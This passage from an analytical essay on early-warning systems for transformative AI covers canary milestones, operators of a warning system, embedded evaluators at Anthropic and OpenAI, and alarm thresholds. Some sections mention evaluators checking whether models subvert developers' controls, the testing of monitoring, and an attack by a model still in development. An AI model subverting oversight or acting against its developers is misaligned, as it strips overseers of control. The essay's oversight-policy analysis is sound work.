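Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. They found three candidates:

- representing things as separate, abstract parts that a system can recombine, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning
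- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and update old interpretations
- reasoning about things it cannot see, such as intentions

The milestones came from interviews, but the two authors drew the arrows themselves, so they call the map far from definitive. They also note that a vague milestone may turn out to be several, that a new arrow can turn an unimportant milestone into a canary, and that the map might show AI researchers what to work on next. A canary also only helps if time passes between reaching that milestone and the arrival of transformative AI, which the method does not guarantee.

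Later events exposed another problem. By late 2026, AI had helped to prove famous theorems. If the map was right, models must already have acquired the first ability, but nobody can say when because nobody had attached a test to it. If models helped prove the theorems without that ability, the arrow was wrong, and nobody noticed that either. The exercise was meant as an illustration, so this hardly refutes it, but a canary has to be an event that observers can detect.

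The method would probably work better on adoption than on the nature of intelligence. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest looking for early signs of AI manipulating voters by asking people who run online political campaigns what still limits them. Researchers could likewise ask insurers and accountants why they don't hand whole jobs to AI. If most said that somebody has to check everything, consistency would be the canary, and Narayanan's team has already measured it.

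### Who could run it

A warning system needs an operator who can see inside AI companies, since that is where a research feedback loop would show first. There are four main candidates:

| Operator | What it could see | What the public would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, on a fixed schedule | Everything about itself | Regular figures | The company measures itself |
| Outside aggregator | What companies submit | One figure for the industry | Too few companies to stay anonymous |
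| Confidential government agency | What the law lets it demand | Warnings, if any | Small staff, no outside criticism |
| Evaluators inside companies | The systems and people each company allows | Reports with redactions | Access depends on the company |

Cotra's proposal that companies publish their best internal scores every three months is the easiest to adopt, because companies already publish scores when they release models. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she ranked such scores as the easiest evidence to collect and the least informative. She doubts that even perfect scores on current tests would show that a model was dangerous. Before sounding an alarm, she would want to see that a company was making discoveries faster than before, which she calls a very late but very clear signal.

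Companies have reasons to keep that to themselves. A company that reveals it is speeding up invites competitors to copy it, and one that reveals it is slowing down may lose investors. An aggregator could collect private figures and publish only an average, but Cotra points out that people could guess which company reported which figure. Suppose three companies reported an average acceleration of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. If one company's own figure was 2, and a competitor's public report said the competitor's pace had not changed, which means a figure of 1, the first company could work out that the third stood at 1.5. An average is also the wrong number for a warning because it can hide the company to worry about. If four companies stand at 1 and a fifth at 3, the average is only 1.4. An aggregator should publish the highest figure instead.

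METR has come closest to doing this job, though for a different question. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside companies would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so competitors will evidently cooperate with one outside assessor if the terms suit them.

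Governments could demand the information instead. Australia's Productivity Commission, for example, can require almost any company in the country to hand over documents. Cotra thinks reporting to such a body would be better than nothing but much worse than publishing. Nobody yet knows exactly which figures matter, so she wants many researchers to analyze the data and argue about it. She doubts that 10 or even 50 officials could interpret it quickly enough, or that people would believe them.

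She also thinks a warning has to become common knowledge. She compares this to President Biden's 2024 debate performance, which everyone could watch and which led to weeks of public argument before he left the race. A small group of officials could not have achieved that on its own authority. If a well-known skeptic such as Narayanan publicly changed his mind after looking at the data, that would carry more weight than any classified memo. Rumors from AI companies' staff already circulate in San Francisco, but governments can't use them to justify expensive decisions.

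The case for confidentiality is strongest for technical details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Publishing a new training method would also speed up every competitor, which could start the feedback loop that a warning system is meant to detect.

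But most of what Cotra asks for is numbers, and a company can say how fast it is improving without explaining how. The objection to publishing these numbers is mainly commercial, and it seems weak compared with the public's interest in knowing them. It would be most sensible for companies to publish the numbers and let outsiders check the methods behind them in confidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

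Both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders do that kind of checking in autumn 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside tests of finished models are not enough. The Hugging Face attack came from a model still in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would work in its offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by 春夏冬 (2026) reports that they get almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Under the earlier terms, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe in *Review of the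 "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, it could have blocked a review entirely, but did not. Redactions can still remove a great deal, as METR's report on Anthropic's research speed showed.

OpenAI's scheme, which began in November, is narrower. The four assessors have these tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls |
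| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior |
| METR | Looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and testing its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that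 it expects the relationships to deepen.

The terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also let Apollo publish information from conversations only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right matters for a warning system because readers who know that an assessor could not answer a question won't take the lack of a finding as a sign that nothing is wrong.

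Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI started the program without being forced to, but says it falls short of Altman's promise. The bigger gap for anyone watching for transformative AI is that none of the program's four tasks is to measure how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research. All four concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch them misbehaving. Even a thorough inspection could therefore miss an acceleration, and outsiders have no equivalent for OpenAI of METR's estimate for Anthropic.

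### How much evidence is enough

Where to set a threshold depends on what the warning would lead people to do. Call the cost of acting on a false alarm F, and the harm that timely action would prevent M. If p is the chance that the transformation is under way, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F from false alarms, and not acting has an expected cost of pM from misses. Acting is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

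p > F / (F + M).

M includes only the harm that the response would prevent. If nothing useful can be done, M is zero and no threshold makes sense, however terrible the event would be.

This gives each response its own threshold. The cost ratios below are only illustrative, and the last column assumes a starting belief of 10 percent and independent signals with a ratio of 3 each:

| Response | F : M | Belief needed | Signals needed |
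|---|---|---|---|
| Collect better data and run more tests | 1 : 19 | 5% | None |
| Require monthly reports and draft emergency laws | 1 : 4 | 20% | One |
| Start paying income support to displaced workers | 2 : 3 | 40% | Two |
| Halt the largest training runs | 7 : 3 | 70% | Three |

If all three signals had the same cause, the estimated probability would stop at 25 percent, and only the first two responses would be justified. A government that treated the signals as independent would halt training runs on the evidence of a single stock market boom.

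Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, since wasting some effort on monitoring is better than missing a major change. By this formula they are right, but only because monitoring takes few resources. People who disagree about whether the evidence for transformative AI is "strong enough" often have different responses in mind, and each side may be right about the response it is considering.

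The threshold for each indicator also has to account for the number of indicators. Suppose a system has ten independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any month. At least one will give a false alarm in 40 percent of months, and people will soon ignore the system. If the system requires three of the ten to go off together, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1 percent. That protection disappears if the indicators share a cause, because they can then give false alarms together as easily as one can alone.

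### Agreeing on the response first

Sahm designed her rule to trigger automatic government payments to people as soon as it signaled a recession, so that help would not wait for Congress to agree that one had begun. According to Reason, the political system never adopted the idea.

The Sahm rule's 2024 signal is a good test of whether payments should be automatic. Sahm's 2019 proposal set the first year's payments at 0.7 percent of GDP, so in 2024 the government would have sent out about $200 billion for a recession that did not happen. Sahm could see that the signal was doubtful. But without an agreement in advance, officials spend the months when help would do the most good arguing about whether a recession has started. A compromise is to make the cheap steps automatic and have the signal force a decision on the expensive ones, which a named official must approve or reject by a fixed date,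 with reasons.

Cotra would want AI companies to move as much AI labor as possible from building better AI to defending against it. No company would want to do that alone, because its competitors would overtake it, so an agreement would have to bind all of the leading companies. They are more likely to sign before anyone knows who will be ahead when the warning is triggered. People who expect slow adoption should have little reason to object to the agreement, since they think its condition will never be met.

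A threshold with consequences gives companies a reason to stay just below it. METR already doubted that Anthropic was below its early-warning threshold, at a time when nothing major depended on the answer. If crossing the threshold meant halting a training run, the judgment calls in the measurement would matter far more, and the company should not make them.

The agreement also needs a revision date. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to almost solved in eight months, so a threshold tied to a particular test can become meaningless within a year. The agreement could fix the response and the process for choosing new tests, and let an independent panel replace the tests on a schedule. It could also bar the companies and the government from changing the tests once a warning looked likely.
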